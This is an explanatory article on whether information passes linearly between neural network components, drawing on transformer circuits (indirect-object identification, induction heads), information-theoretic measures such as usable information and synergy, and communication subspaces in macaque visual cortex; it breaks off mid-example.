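# Is information transfer between the components of a neural network linear, or does it involve computation?

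## What happens when one part of a network passes information to another?

The parts of an artificial neural network perform numerical operations and pass lists of numbers to one another. Researchers can describe what many of these parts do in trained networks. For example, one responds to a repeated word and another copies a name. They know less about how information passes between the parts. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) wrote in *Talking Heads* that it is "not well understood" how a language model represents and routes the features that its early layers send to later ones.

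GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A component called head 3.0 (layer 3, head 0, counting from zero) responds to the second "John" as a repeat. Six layers later, head 9.9 copies "Mary" rather than "John" into the prediction, partly because of head 3.0's output. The transfer between the two heads may be linear, meaning that one fixed matrix, the same for every sentence, would turn what head 3.0 sent into what head 9.9 received. Or it may involve computation by the components in between, so that what head 9.9 received also depended on the rest of the sentence.

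### Activations, directions and subspaces

A layer is one stage of a network's calculation. For a given input, it produces a list of numbers called its activation vector. The main activation vector in GPT-2 small has 768 entries, so it is a point in a 768-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a particular mix of the entries. A subspace is everything that can be made by combining a few directions, such as the flat plane that two directions form in three-dimensional space.

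Directions matter because information can be spread across several entries. Suppose a layer with two neurons carries a temperature t and a pressure p, with one neuron holding t + p and the other t − p. Neither neuron alone gives t or p, but half their sum is t and half their difference is p, so each quantity has its own direction. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that trained networks can be organised like this, with separate functions in separate subspaces that are "rotated off the coordinate axes".

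For this reason a component can be any part of a network that an analyst treats as one item: a layer, an attention head, a feed-forward block, a neuron or a subspace. The component that sends information is the source and the one that receives it is the target. A linear map is multiplication by a fixed matrix, with a constant offset allowed. (There are several senses in which a transfer can be linear, and they come apart, but this one is enough to begin with.)

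### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. That vector begins the residual stream, the running vector at each token position, which every component reads and to which it adds its output. The view of the model as components around a shared stream comes largely from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At position i, the vector that a layer receives is

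$$x_i = \text{embedding}_i + \sum_{c} \Delta_c(i)$$

where the embedding is the starting vector (including any encoding of position) and $\Delta_c(i)$ is what the earlier component c added there. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, points out that the sum is exact, so the stream vector splits without remainder into contributions from identifiable sources. He compares the stream to a wide radio band on which each component sends and receives on frequencies of its own. There is also no other route. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets it down as a formal proposition that, in a standard transformer, components communicate across layers and positions only through the stream.

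What a component adds to the residual stream stays there until a later component cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain neurons and heads do this by reading a direction and writing its negative. Space in the stream is limited because a feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by about 100 to 1. Attention heads are much narrower than the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions wide, so two heads can easily use separate subspaces and never interact.

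An attention head moves information from one token position to another. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write its output at position i as

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

The matrix $W_{OV}$, which is fixed once training ends, determines what the head copies from position j. It reduces the stream vector there to the head's own width (64 numbers in GPT-2 small) and expands the result back to full size. The attention weights $a_{ij}$ determine how much the head copies from each position. To get them, the head computes a query vector from position i and a key vector from each position up to i, and uses the dot product of the query with each key as a score. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that sum to 1. If "Mary" gets 0.9 of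 the weight, the head's output is mostly the stream vector at "Mary" multiplied by $W_{OV}$.

A feed-forward block processes each position separately. It computes $g(xW_{in})W_{out}$, where x is the vector at that position and g is a nonlinear activation function applied to each number separately. The simplest such function replaces negative numbers with zero, and GPT-2 uses a smooth variant of it. Each neuron in the block takes the dot product of x with one vector, applies g, and uses the result to scale a second vector, which is added to the block's output. These blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

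Modern transformers also normalise the stream vector each time a block reads it. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. Llama 2 and many later models use a variant that skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by a fixed unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

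### Which steps are linear

| Step | Operation | Linear? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading from the stream | multiply by a fixed input matrix | yes |
| Writing to the stream | multiply by a fixed output matrix | yes |
| Adding to the stream | sum of vectors | yes |
| Unembedding | multiply by a fixed matrix | yes |
| Normalisation | divide by the vector's own spread | no |
| Attention weights | multiply queries by keys, then softmax | no |
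| Activation function | bend each neuron's value | no |

Dividing by the standard deviation is the only nonlinear part of normalisation, since subtracting the mean is a fixed linear map. The division preserves the direction a source writes along, but the amount the target receives depends on everything else in the stream. Suppose a source writes 2 units along some direction. If the stream's standard deviation at that position is 4, the target receives 0.5 units (before the learned scale). In another sentence, where other components have pushed the standard deviation to 8, it receives 0.25.

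Attention depends more heavily on the context. A head uses the residual stream both to compute its weights and as the content those weights multiply, so its output would not be linear even without the softmax. With the weights held fixed, the head is a linear map, which makes much of the later analysis possible. Attention weights and normalisation factors are both gates, meaning quantities the model computes from the input to scale or select what passes.

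An activation function can do more than rescale its input. For example, a neuron might output zero until its input exceeds 1.5, and then output the excess. If two sources each supply 1, either one alone produces zero, but both together produce 0.5. Elhage and colleagues note that they cannot linearise a feed-forward block the way they linearise attention, because of the activation function.

The plain addition in the table is a design choice, and some recent models do not use it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a widened stream with a mixing matrix between layers. The matrix has non-negative entries, and each of its rows and columns sums to one. *Motif 3* (2026) uses four parallel streams and computes the mixing separately for each token. The model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) replaces the running sum with a weighted sum, using a softmax over earlier layer outputs to set the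 weights for each token. In the last two designs, the stream itself contains gates. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) warns that most interpretability techniques assume a single residual stream and do not transfer directly to models with several. Findings about linear transfer in older models may therefore need rechecking in these newer ones.

### Mary, John and the repeated cat

The Mary sentence belongs to a task called indirect-object identification. Each sentence introduces two people, repeats one of them as the subject, and stops just before the other, the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 such sentences. It scored the indirect object above the subject in 99.3% of them and gave the right name an average probability of 49%. They traced most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads, of which three kinds do the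 main work:

- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write its position into the stream.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the final word, "to". They attend to the second "John" and write a signal that changes the queries of the name-mover heads, which then give less attention to "John".
- Name-mover heads also act at the final word. They attend to the names and copy whichever they attend to, and by then that is mostly "Mary".

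One such chain, in Merullo and colleagues' numbering, runs from head 3.0 (duplicate-token) through head 7.9 (S-inhibition) to head 9.9 (name-mover). Other heads partly take over when the name-movers are missing, which complicates any attempt to add up the heads' effects.

The last step, from the residual stream to the prediction, looks close to linear, with a single matrix copying the name once it has been selected by the attention weight. Wang and colleagues took the stream vector at a name's position after the first feed-forward block, multiplied it by a name-mover head's fixed $W_{OV}$, and then applied the final normalisation and the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

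Earlier in the circuit, the S-inhibition heads send a signal that contains both the identity of the repeated name and its position. Wang and colleagues found that the position has the larger effect. They call this communicating by pointers, meaning that the heads pass on where a piece of information is without copying it. Head 9.9 may well read the pointer with a fixed matrix, but the pointer's influence on the prediction is nonlinear because it acts through the name-mover's queries, and therefore through a softmax.

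Wang and colleagues also left the feed-forward blocks unexplained. Removing any single block other than the first did little harm, but removing all the blocks after the first left the model unable to do the task. This gap matters for the question of transfer because, when they traced a "direct" path from one head to another, they let it run through feed-forward blocks as well as along the residual stream. An arrow between two heads in their diagram can therefore contain nonlinear steps.

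Induction heads are a simpler example. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it, whatever the tokens are. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it promotes "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads as heads that, on repeated sequences of random tokens, attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and raise that token's logit.

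Predicting "sat" after a second "cat" takes two attention heads in different layers. A previous-token head in the earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "sat" also contains information about "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head's query matches the key at "sat" because of that information, and the head copies "sat". The mechanism fails if the information does not arrive in a form that the key matrix picks up. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in models with two attention layers and none in models with one.

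Models depend heavily on these heads for at least some tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) silenced every induction head in models that had to predict artificial token sequences. Accuracy fell to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, while a 3-billion-parameter model lost most of its accuracy but stayed above chance. Silencing the same number of other heads had little effect. It is less certain how much of large models' general ability to learn from context depends on induction heads, and Olsson and colleagues describe their own evidence on this as correlational.

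*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) treats the two mechanisms as distinct types because induction is mechanical copying, while the Mary task requires keeping track of who is who. But they overlap in practice. Wang and colleagues found induction heads inside the Mary circuit, where their output helps mark the position of the first "John". Both examples come from small models, and *Architecture, Not Scale* cites evidence that circuits in larger models are denser and harder to isolate.

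### Why the answer matters for interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use a trained network's weights and activations to work out the procedure it carries out. This is much faster if transfer is linear, because all the computation then happens inside components, which they can study one at a time. They can calculate the link between two components by multiplying the source's write matrix by the target's read matrix, and the product is the same for every input.

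If transfer is not linear, the links between components need explaining too. If there is a gate on the route, an explanation has to include what sets it, and a link that looks strong on one set of sentences may be weak on another. A feed-forward block on the route may combine the signal with something else before it reaches the target. In GPT-2 small, four feed-forward blocks operate between head 3.0 and head 7.9, and each reads the stream at the second "John" and adds to it before head 7.9 reads from that position.

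## When is a transfer linear, and when is it computation?

Whether the route from head 3.0 to head 7.9 is linear depends partly on what "linear" means. Researchers use the word for at least five claims, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another. In this section, x is the source's activation vector and y = f(x) is what the target receives.

- A transfer is linear by construction if only fixed weights lie between source and target. Then y = Wx + c for every x the source could produce, with the same matrix W and offset c each time.
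- It is linear on average if one matrix, fitted to a dataset, predicts y from x across that dataset. The usual score is R², the share of the variance in y that the fit predicts. A perfect fit scores 1, and a fit no better than guessing the mean scores 0.
- It is linear near one input if a small change to a particular x changes y by a fixed matrix times that change. The matrix is the Jacobian, which holds the derivative of every entry of y with respect to every entry of x.
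- It is linear once the gates are fixed if y = G(x)x, where the matrix G(x) depends on the input only through gates such as attention weights. Freezing the gates at the values they had on one input leaves a linear map.
- It is additive across sources if y is a sum of terms that each depend on one source alone, so that a source contributes the same amount whatever the others do.

### Which claims imply which

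Linearity by construction implies the other four. If y = Wx + c always holds, a linear fit is perfect on any dataset, the Jacobian is W everywhere, and there are no gates to hold fixed. Splitting x into sources splits Wx into one term per source.

A transfer can behave linearly without being linear by construction. The function relu(x) replaces negative numbers with zero. The expression relu(x) − relu(−x) equals x for every x, so a network that computes it behaves exactly like a linear map even though it contains two nonlinear units. Measured inputs and outputs therefore cannot show that a transfer is linear by construction; someone has to examine how the network is built.

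How linear a function is on average depends on the dataset as well as the function. If x is always positive, relu(x) is just x and a line fits it perfectly. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best line has slope 0.5 and an R² of 0.8, which is high given that relu sets half of these inputs to zero.

A line that fits well on average can also be badly wrong about the effect of small changes. Over the same range, y = x + 0.1 sin(100x) has an R² above 0.98, but its true slope swings between −9 and 11. Conversely, y = x² is approximately linear near every input, but the best line through it over a range centred on zero is flat and has an R² of 0. Linearity near one input is a weak claim, since any smooth function satisfies it.

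Fixing the gates can give a different matrix from the Jacobian. For example, x² can be written as a gate x multiplying a content x. At x = 3, fixing the gate gives a slope of 3, but the derivative is 6 because a change in x also changes the gate. Likewise, an attention head's Jacobian includes the shift in its attention weights, which the fixed-gate map omits. For ReLU, the two agree except at zero, because the gate is either 0 or 1 and a small enough change in the input does not flip it.

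The effects of two sources can be additive without being linear, as in a² + b². In a transformer, though, the target acts on the sum of its sources' contributions. If the target's function f is continuous and f(u + v) = f(u) + f(v) for every possible pair of contributions u and v, then f must be linear. A nonlinear target can still be additive for particular sources, for example when their contributions affect different neurons. When the target isn't additive, part of each source's effect depends on the other sources, and that part is an interaction effect.

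### Copying, AND and XOR

For example, let a and b be independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The target might copy a, compute AND (1 only if both are 1), or compute XOR (1 if exactly one is 1).

Copying has an R² of 1, since the target is a. For AND, the target equals the product ab, which has mean 1/4 and variance 3/16. Each input has variance 1/4, and its covariance with the target is 1/4 − (1/2)(1/4) = 1/8. Because the inputs are independent, the best slope for each is its covariance divided by its variance, which is 1/2. Matching the means then fixes the offset:

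$$\hat{y} = 0.5a + 0.5b - 0.25$$

The fit predicts −0.25 for (0,0), 0.25 for (0,1) and (1,0), and 0.75 for (1,1). Every prediction misses by 0.25, so the mean squared error is 1/16 and

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{1/16}{3/16} = \frac{2}{3}$$

For XOR, each input has zero covariance with the target, because the output is 1 half the time whatever that input's value is. The best linear fit is therefore the constant 0.5, with an R² of 0.

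AND is more misleading than XOR because its R² of two thirds makes it look mostly linear. The problem gets worse when the inputs are unbalanced, because R² changes with how often they are on even though the function stays the same. When each input is 1 with probability p, the R² for AND is 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.95 at p = 0.9 and 0.18 at p = 0.1. Even XOR reaches 0.78 at p = 0.1, because it equals a + b except when both inputs are on, which happens only 1% of the time. A high R² on ordinary data is therefore compatible with a conjunction that matters only on rare inputs. The same caution applies to linear recoverability, which is the R² for a whole block on held-out data.

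A small network can compute XOR with two relu units:

$$\text{relu}(a+b) - 2\,\text{relu}(a+b-1)$$

The total a + b is 0, 1 or 2, and the output is 0, 1 and 0 respectively. The output is a piecewise linear function of that total. Between 0 and 1 only the first unit is on, and the output rises at the same rate as a + b. Above 1 both units are on, and the output falls at that rate. While the units' on-off states stay fixed, the network is a linear map and its Jacobian is exact. But extending the rising piece to (1,1) gives 2, and the correct output is 0. The only nonlinearity is the switch from one piece to the other. A Jacobian taken inside either piece doesn't capture that switch, and three of the four bit pairs lie exactly on a kink, where there is no single Jacobian.

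### Can a linear map compute anything?

A linear transfer can be a computation in the ordinary sense of the word. A Fourier transform, for example, is a linear map and is usually called a computation. A matrix can subtract one quantity from another, as in the earlier example where half the difference of two neurons recovered the pressure. It can also mix sources and permanently discard information, as an attention head does when it reduces the stream vector to fewer dimensions. Which mixtures survive strongly affects any component that reads the result.

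There is also a good case for withholding the word. A chain of linear maps collapses into one matrix, so adding stages to it adds nothing. And no linear map can form a conjunction. Suppose f is linear, with an offset allowed. Then

$$f(1,1) = f(1,0) + f(0,1) - f(0,0)$$

If f is 0 for the three pairs on the right, it must also be 0 for (1,1), so it cannot be AND. Applying a threshold of 0.5 to the fit for AND would give the correct outputs, since only (1,1) is predicted above 0.5, but the threshold is nonlinear. The fit for XOR predicts the same value for every pair, so no threshold can produce XOR from it.

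Whether a function is linear depends on which kind of addition is used. XOR is linear in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, but not under ordinary addition of real numbers. Ordinary addition is the relevant kind for a neural network, because that is how the stream combines its sources.

The narrower usage seems more useful for questions about transfer, since it separates the links that one matrix describes completely from those that also depend on the rest of the input. But this is a choice about words, and an independent measure of information that separated the two cases would be more satisfying.

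### Mutual information and usable information

Mutual information cannot separate linear transfer from nonlinear computation. It is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it measures dependence of any kind. Applying an invertible map to either variable leaves the mutual information unchanged, whether the map is linear or nonlinear.

Mutual information measures how much information a transfer keeps, so it doesn't distinguish linear transfer from computation. Suppose a source holds two bits, a and b, and a component replaces them with a and c, where c = a XOR b. No information is lost, because b = a XOR c, so the new pair has the same mutual information with b as the old pair, one bit. But a linear fit for b has an R² of 1 from the old pair and 0 from the new pair. Mutual information does fall when a map discards information, but many linear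 maps do that too.

A different approach is to limit the reader, meaning whatever model predicts the target from the data. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a set V of prediction models that the reader may use. The uncertainty left after seeing X is the lowest average error that any of those models achieves:

$$H_V(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in V} \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

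Here f[x](y) is the probability (or density) that the model f assigns to y after seeing x. Usable information is the drop in this uncertainty when the reader goes from seeing nothing to seeing X:

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

If V contains every possible model, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only models that predict a bell curve of fixed width around a linear function of x, it equals R² times the variance of Y. So the R² values above already measure a kind of information, the kind available to a linear model. Multiplying them by the variance of Y gives 0.25 for the copied bit, 0.125 for AND and zero for XOR.

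Usable information can increase along a route. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. A reader with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text, so by Shannon's measure the encrypted message contains as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does. A realistic reader can learn almost nothing from it until somebody decrypts it. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing X cannot raise its mutual information with Y, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) repeats the description. *Data Checklist* (2024) denies that there is a violation, because a derived feature creates no information and only makes existing information easier to use. Both sides agree on the quantities involved. The inequality holds for mutual information, but the corresponding statement about usable information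 is false.

This gives a one-sided test for computation. A linear reader can get anything from x that it can get from Wx, by folding W into its own matrix, so a linear transfer never raises the information usable by a linear reader. A rise between source and target therefore shows that something nonlinear happened on the way, but a fall or no change doesn't rule out computation. For example, the test detects a component that turns (a, c) back into (a, b), where c = a XOR b, because R² for b goes from 0 to 1. The component that first turned (a, b) into (a, c) performed the same XOR but lowered the usable information about b, so the test misses it.

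The test also requires someone to choose Y. A block might compute a feature nobody thought to look for while the usable information about every labelled feature stays the same. Usable information is easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove error bounds that shrink as the sample grows, provided V is simple enough, as the family of linear readers is. When V is a family of neural networks, training may not find the best member, as *Data Checklist* notes.

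### Transfer entropy and synergy

Researchers who study complex systems have their own vocabulary for the same problem, and theirs has a term for computation built in. They divide what a system does with information into storage, transfer and modification. Gohil, Cliff and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating measures of information processing during cognitive tasks*, apply the first two to brain scans of 470 people doing a memory task. Storage is the mutual information between a region's past and its present. Transfer is measured by transfer entropy:

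$$T_{X \to Y} = I(Y_t \,;\, X_{<t} \mid Y_{<t})$$

Transfer entropy is the information that the source's past provides about the target's present, beyond what the target's own past provides. Gohil and colleagues describe it as a nonlinear generalisation of Granger causality, an older statistic that tests whether one series helps to predict another in a regression.

The name "transfer entropy" is misleading here because the measure doesn't distinguish linear transfer from computation. Suppose the target's past and the source are independent fair bits. Transfer entropy is one bit whether the target's next value is a copy of the source, which is linear, or the XOR of the source and the target's own past, which is highly nonlinear. In a transformer, what the residual stream already holds corresponds to the target's past, so the same confusion would arise.

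To separate the two cases, Lizier, Flecker and Williams (2013), in *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification*, use partial information decomposition. This framework, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, splits what two sources provide about a target into four parts. Redundancy (R) is information that either source alone would give. Each source has a unique part (U₁ and U₂). Synergy (S) is information that only the two together give. The parts satisfy

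$$I(X_1; Y) = R + U_1, \qquad I(X_2; Y) = R + U_2$$
$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

In the XOR example, neither source alone gives any information about the output, but both together give one bit, so the whole bit is synergy. In the copying example, all the information is unique to the source.

Lizier and colleagues define information modification as the sum of all the synergistic parts of information transfer, so modification is a part of transfer rather than an alternative to it. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) traces the idea to Langton, who in 1990 described modification as an interaction between pieces of stored or transmitted information. Retrieving, moving or translating a single source does not count as modification.

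They tested the measure on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and update by the same fixed rule, based on their own value and those of their two neighbours. In three chaotic automata, modified information was between 0.55 and 0.81 bits per update and exceeded unmodified information. In two automata known for complex behaviour, about 0.3 bits were modified and roughly 0.7 were unmodified. These results match intuition, but they depend heavily on how much of a cell's history counts as its stored state. In rule 54, one of the complex automata, cutting the history from 16 steps to one raised the modified information from 0.29 to 0.86 bits, even though the cells still followed the same rule.

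The two-bit functions suggest that synergy is not a distinguishing feature of nonlinear computation. The table adds the plain sum a + b to the three earlier functions.

| Target | Linear R² | Bits from both inputs | Bits from a alone | Bits from b alone | Synergy minus redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| copy of a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a + b | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a AND b | 2/3 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
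| a XOR b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column follows from the three equations without further assumptions. The sum is linear, but it has at least half a bit of synergy, because you can't tell from a total of 1 which input was on until you know one of them. By this measure, it is more synergistic on balance than AND. A nonlinear transfer can also have no synergy. If a single source u takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and the target is u², the linear R² is 0, but there is no synergy because there is no second source.

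Synergy indicates that sources have been combined, whether or not the combination is nonlinear. A transformer's residual stream adds its sources together at every layer, so using synergy as the criterion would count much of this linear addition as modification. Anyone using synergy as evidence of computation in a network needs to compare it with the synergy a linear map of the same inputs would produce.

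### The dispute over redundancy

The equations above have four unknowns and only three known quantities, so they determine the difference between synergy and redundancy but neither one separately. Gohil and colleagues report only this difference, which they call net synergy, and find that it shifted toward redundancy during the task. Calculating synergy on its own requires a definition of redundancy. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 approaches since 2010 and find no consensus.

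Even for AND, the amount of synergy depends on the choice of redundancy measure. Williams and Beer's original measure takes the smallest amount of information that any source provides about each outcome, then averages over outcomes. It gives AND 0.311 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy. A measure by Goodwell and Kumar assigns no redundancy to uncorrelated sources, which leaves 0.189 bits of synergy. XOR has one bit of synergy under any measure that keeps redundancy between zero and the amount each source provides alone.

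The best-known objection to the original measure concerns a target that copies two independent bits side by side. The measure gives one bit of redundancy in this case, although the sources have nothing in common, because it compares amounts of information without regard to whether the information is the same. The equations then imply one bit of synergy as well, so pure copying would count as one bit of modification. Lizier and colleagues used this measure for their automata but acknowledged the criticism.

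Many researchers therefore want a rule that independent sources have no redundancy when the target copies them. But the copied pair can also be described as one variable with four values, A, B, C and D, and then it is much less obvious that the sources share no information about it. If relabelling the target should not change the result, a rule that depends on splitting the target into two copies looks suspect. Finn and Lizier reject the rule for roughly this reason. Chicharro keeps it and accepts that relabelling can change the result. For a network, the answer would then depend on how an analyst divides up the target's vector.

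The review by Liardi and colleagues explains that, with three or more sources, provably no measure can satisfy the copying rule, stay unchanged under relabelling and keep every part non-negative while also meeting two basic axioms that all 19 measures satisfy. Some researchers therefore allow negative parts, which they interpret as misinformation about the target.

### A geometric definition of synergy

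Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano (2026), in *An information-geometric formulation of distributed computation*, try to get around the choice by defining synergy first. They start from the joint probability distribution P of two sources and a target, and build two simplified versions of it. In P₁ the second source tells nothing about the target beyond what the first does, and in P₂ the roles are swapped. They then multiply the two together with adjustable weights and look for the blend closest to the real distribution:

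$$S = \min_t \; D\left(P \,\|\, Z\, P_1^{\,t} P_2^{\,1-t}\right)$$

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Z rescales the blend so that its probabilities sum to 1. The remaining distance is the synergy, and redundancy then follows from the equations.

The method also handles several targets, so it can describe how information changes form between input and output. The first tests used five two-bit systems with known answers. When each bit flipped at every step, all the information was unique to its own bit. When only the parity of the pair was preserved (whether the number of 1s was odd or even), all the information was synergistic in both the input and the output. In an XOR gate, synergistic information in the inputs became unique to one output, and running the gate backwards turned unique information into synergistic information.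 When the two bits switched together between 00 and 11, the information was purely redundant. In ten further models with Gaussian variables, each designed to show one form of transfer, the intended quantity grew with the coupling strength and the others stayed near zero.

These checks are sensible but easy, since each system isolates one form of transfer. Copying is a more revealing test. For a target that copies two independent fair bits, the formula gives zero synergy. If each bit is 1 nine times out of ten, it gives about 0.12 bits, even though the target still only copies. Similarly, in the review's comparison of existing measures, an earlier information-geometric measure by Niu and Quinn fails the copying rule. Defining synergy first seems to shift the disagreement rather than resolve it.

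The method also has practical limits. It requires every combination of values to have nonzero probability, so deterministic systems need a little added noise. For continuous variables it currently assumes Gaussian distributions. The number of separate quantities also grows very quickly as variables are added, so the method can't handle a layer with 768 dimensions unless someone first reduces it to a few variables.

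### Where the boundary of a component falls

One can measure departures from additivity without defining redundancy. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (Dehghani, 2026) fits the best model in which each input adds a separate term to the log-odds of a yes-or-no output. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of yes to the probability of no.) The mutual information then splits exactly into a direct part, which this model captures, and an interaction part, which it misses. Neither part can be negative.

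On this account, XOR is entirely interaction, while AND is entirely direct. A model with large enough weights on a and b can approximate AND as closely as desired, because the curve that converts log-odds to probabilities acts as a threshold. AND is not additive on the scale of the output itself, so a claim that sources add up has to specify the scale.

Dehghani's main argument is that the split also depends on which variables the observer has. He constructs three variables, each +1 or −1, that depend on each other only through the product of all three. Any two of them are independent, and at the coupling strength he chose, the three-way dependence is 0.823 bits. If the observer instead records only the first variable and whether the other two are equal, those two quantities share the full 0.823 bits as an ordinary pairwise relation. The three-way interaction no longer appears in the description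 because the variable that records equality already contains it.

Simplification of this kind can discard most of the information. Another of his examples is a model neuron with six inputs in two groups of three, where a group affects the output only when all three of its inputs are on. When the observer sees all six inputs, 55% of the available information is direct. The direct share rises to 96% if the observer sees only a capped total for each group, and to 100% with a single averaged signal. Over the same steps, the available information falls by 85%. He uses the term "denominator trap" for reading a high direct share as a sign of a simple mechanism, since the share can rise just because the simplification discarded the interactions along with most of the other information.

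Dehghani writes about biological neurons, but the same choice arises in a transformer. Suppose a feed-forward block detects that two features are present together and writes the result to the residual stream, where a later head reads it with a fixed matrix. The transfer from the block's output to the head's input is linear, apart from normalisation. The transfer from the block's input to the head's input is nonlinear, because it includes detecting the two features together. Both descriptions are correct, and they differ only in whether they count the block as part of the source or part of the route.

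## What is a communication subspace, and how is it found in recordings?

In brain recordings, anatomy usually determines the boundary between the source and the target. V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision, connects densely to the neighbouring area V2. In *Cortical areas interact through a communication subspace*, Semedo, Zandvakili and colleagues (2019) recorded from both areas in macaques and found that only a few directions of V1 activity predicted fluctuations in V2. They called the space spanned by these directions a communication subspace. The other directions are private, because V1 activity can change along them without any matching change in V2.

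Neuroscientists have several names for much the same idea, including "shared subspace". *Estimating null and potent modes of feedforward communication in a computational model* uses "potent modes" for what reaches the target and "null modes" for what does not. *Decomposing the modulation of interactions between neuronal populations* uses the term "additive interaction subspaces" for what the standard method finds. "Transfer subspace" is not a usual name for any of these.

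### Recording two areas at once

*Inter-area communication in the brain*, Semedo's doctoral thesis (2018), describes the experiment in detail. Three anaesthetised macaques viewed drifting striped patterns at eight orientations, 400 times each. Semedo counted each neuron's spikes in 100-millisecond bins, ten per viewing, and subtracted the neuron's average response to that pattern at that point in the viewing. This left the fluctuations from one viewing to the next. Without this step, V1 and V2 would look related simply because both respond to the same pattern. Five recording sessions at eight orientations gave 40 data sets.

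For comparison with V2, he also set aside some V1 neurons as a second target, matched to the V2 neurons in number and firing rate. Each target had 15 to 31 neurons, and the remaining 64 to 135 V1 neurons were the source for both.

| Average over data sets | Target in V2 | Target in V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance predicted by one source neuron | 1.35% | 1.11% |
| Variance predicted by all source neurons | 15.2% | 12.9% |
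| Source dimensions needed | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Dimensions of the target's own activity | 5.0 | 3.7 |

The source predicted both targets about equally well, but predicting V2 took fewer dimensions. V2's activity had more dimensions than the V1 target's, so the difference wasn't due to V2 having simpler activity. Predicting the V1 target took about as many dimensions as its activity had, while predicting V2 took fewer than half as many as V2's activity had.

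The 40 data sets come from only three animals, so treating them as independent overstates the evidence. When Semedo averaged within each of the five sessions, the small difference in predicted variance was no longer significant, but the difference in the number of dimensions remained significant.

### Reduced-rank regression

The simplest model predicts each target neuron as a weighted sum of source neurons. Let X hold the source activity, with a row for each time bin and a column for each neuron, and let Y hold the target activity in the same format. The model is

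$$Y \approx XB$$

Each column of B contains the weights for one target neuron. If twenty target neurons have twenty unrelated columns, a change in almost any direction of source activity will affect at least one of them. But if every column is a mixture of the same two columns, B has rank 2 and only two source directions matter. Reduced-rank regression finds the best B of a chosen rank m. Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, give the steps:

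1. Fit B by least squares with no limit on its rank: $B_{LS} = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top Y$.
2. Compute the predicted target activity, $XB_{LS}$, and find the m directions along which these predictions vary most. These are their top m principal components. Put them in the columns of a matrix V.
3. Keep only that part of the fit: $B_m = B_{LS}VV^\top$. The columns of $B_{LS}V$ are the weightings of source neurons that predict the target, and they define the communication subspace.

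The second step works because the error of any low-rank fit is the sum of two parts. One is the error of the unrestricted fit, which does not depend on m. The other is the squared distance between the low-rank and unrestricted predictions, and keeping the top principal components minimizes it.

The rank, m, still has to be chosen. A higher rank always fits the data at least as well, but partly by fitting noise. Semedo therefore used cross-validation. He split each data set into ten parts, fitted the model on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set. He then took the smallest m whose score was within one standard error of the best. The low-rank models predicted V2 almost as well as an unrestricted model, with an average R² of 0.150 against 0.152.

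The number of dimensions found depends on the amount of data and the method. With 100 viewings per pattern instead of 400, Semedo could detect only about one dimension for either target. Wu and Pillow re-analysed one of the sessions, with 111 V1 neurons and 37 V2 neurons, and found the best rank was 4. When they added a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights to reduce overfitting, the best rank rose to 7. Semedo claims only that V1–V2 interactions have fewer dimensions than V1–V1 interactions, which would still hold if better methods raised both counts.

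### How activity can stay private

Suppose a source has two neurons, a = c + d and b = c − d, where c and d vary independently with variances 9 and 1. The neurons mostly rise and fall together, and this shared movement accounts for 90% of the source's variance. Two target neurons receive

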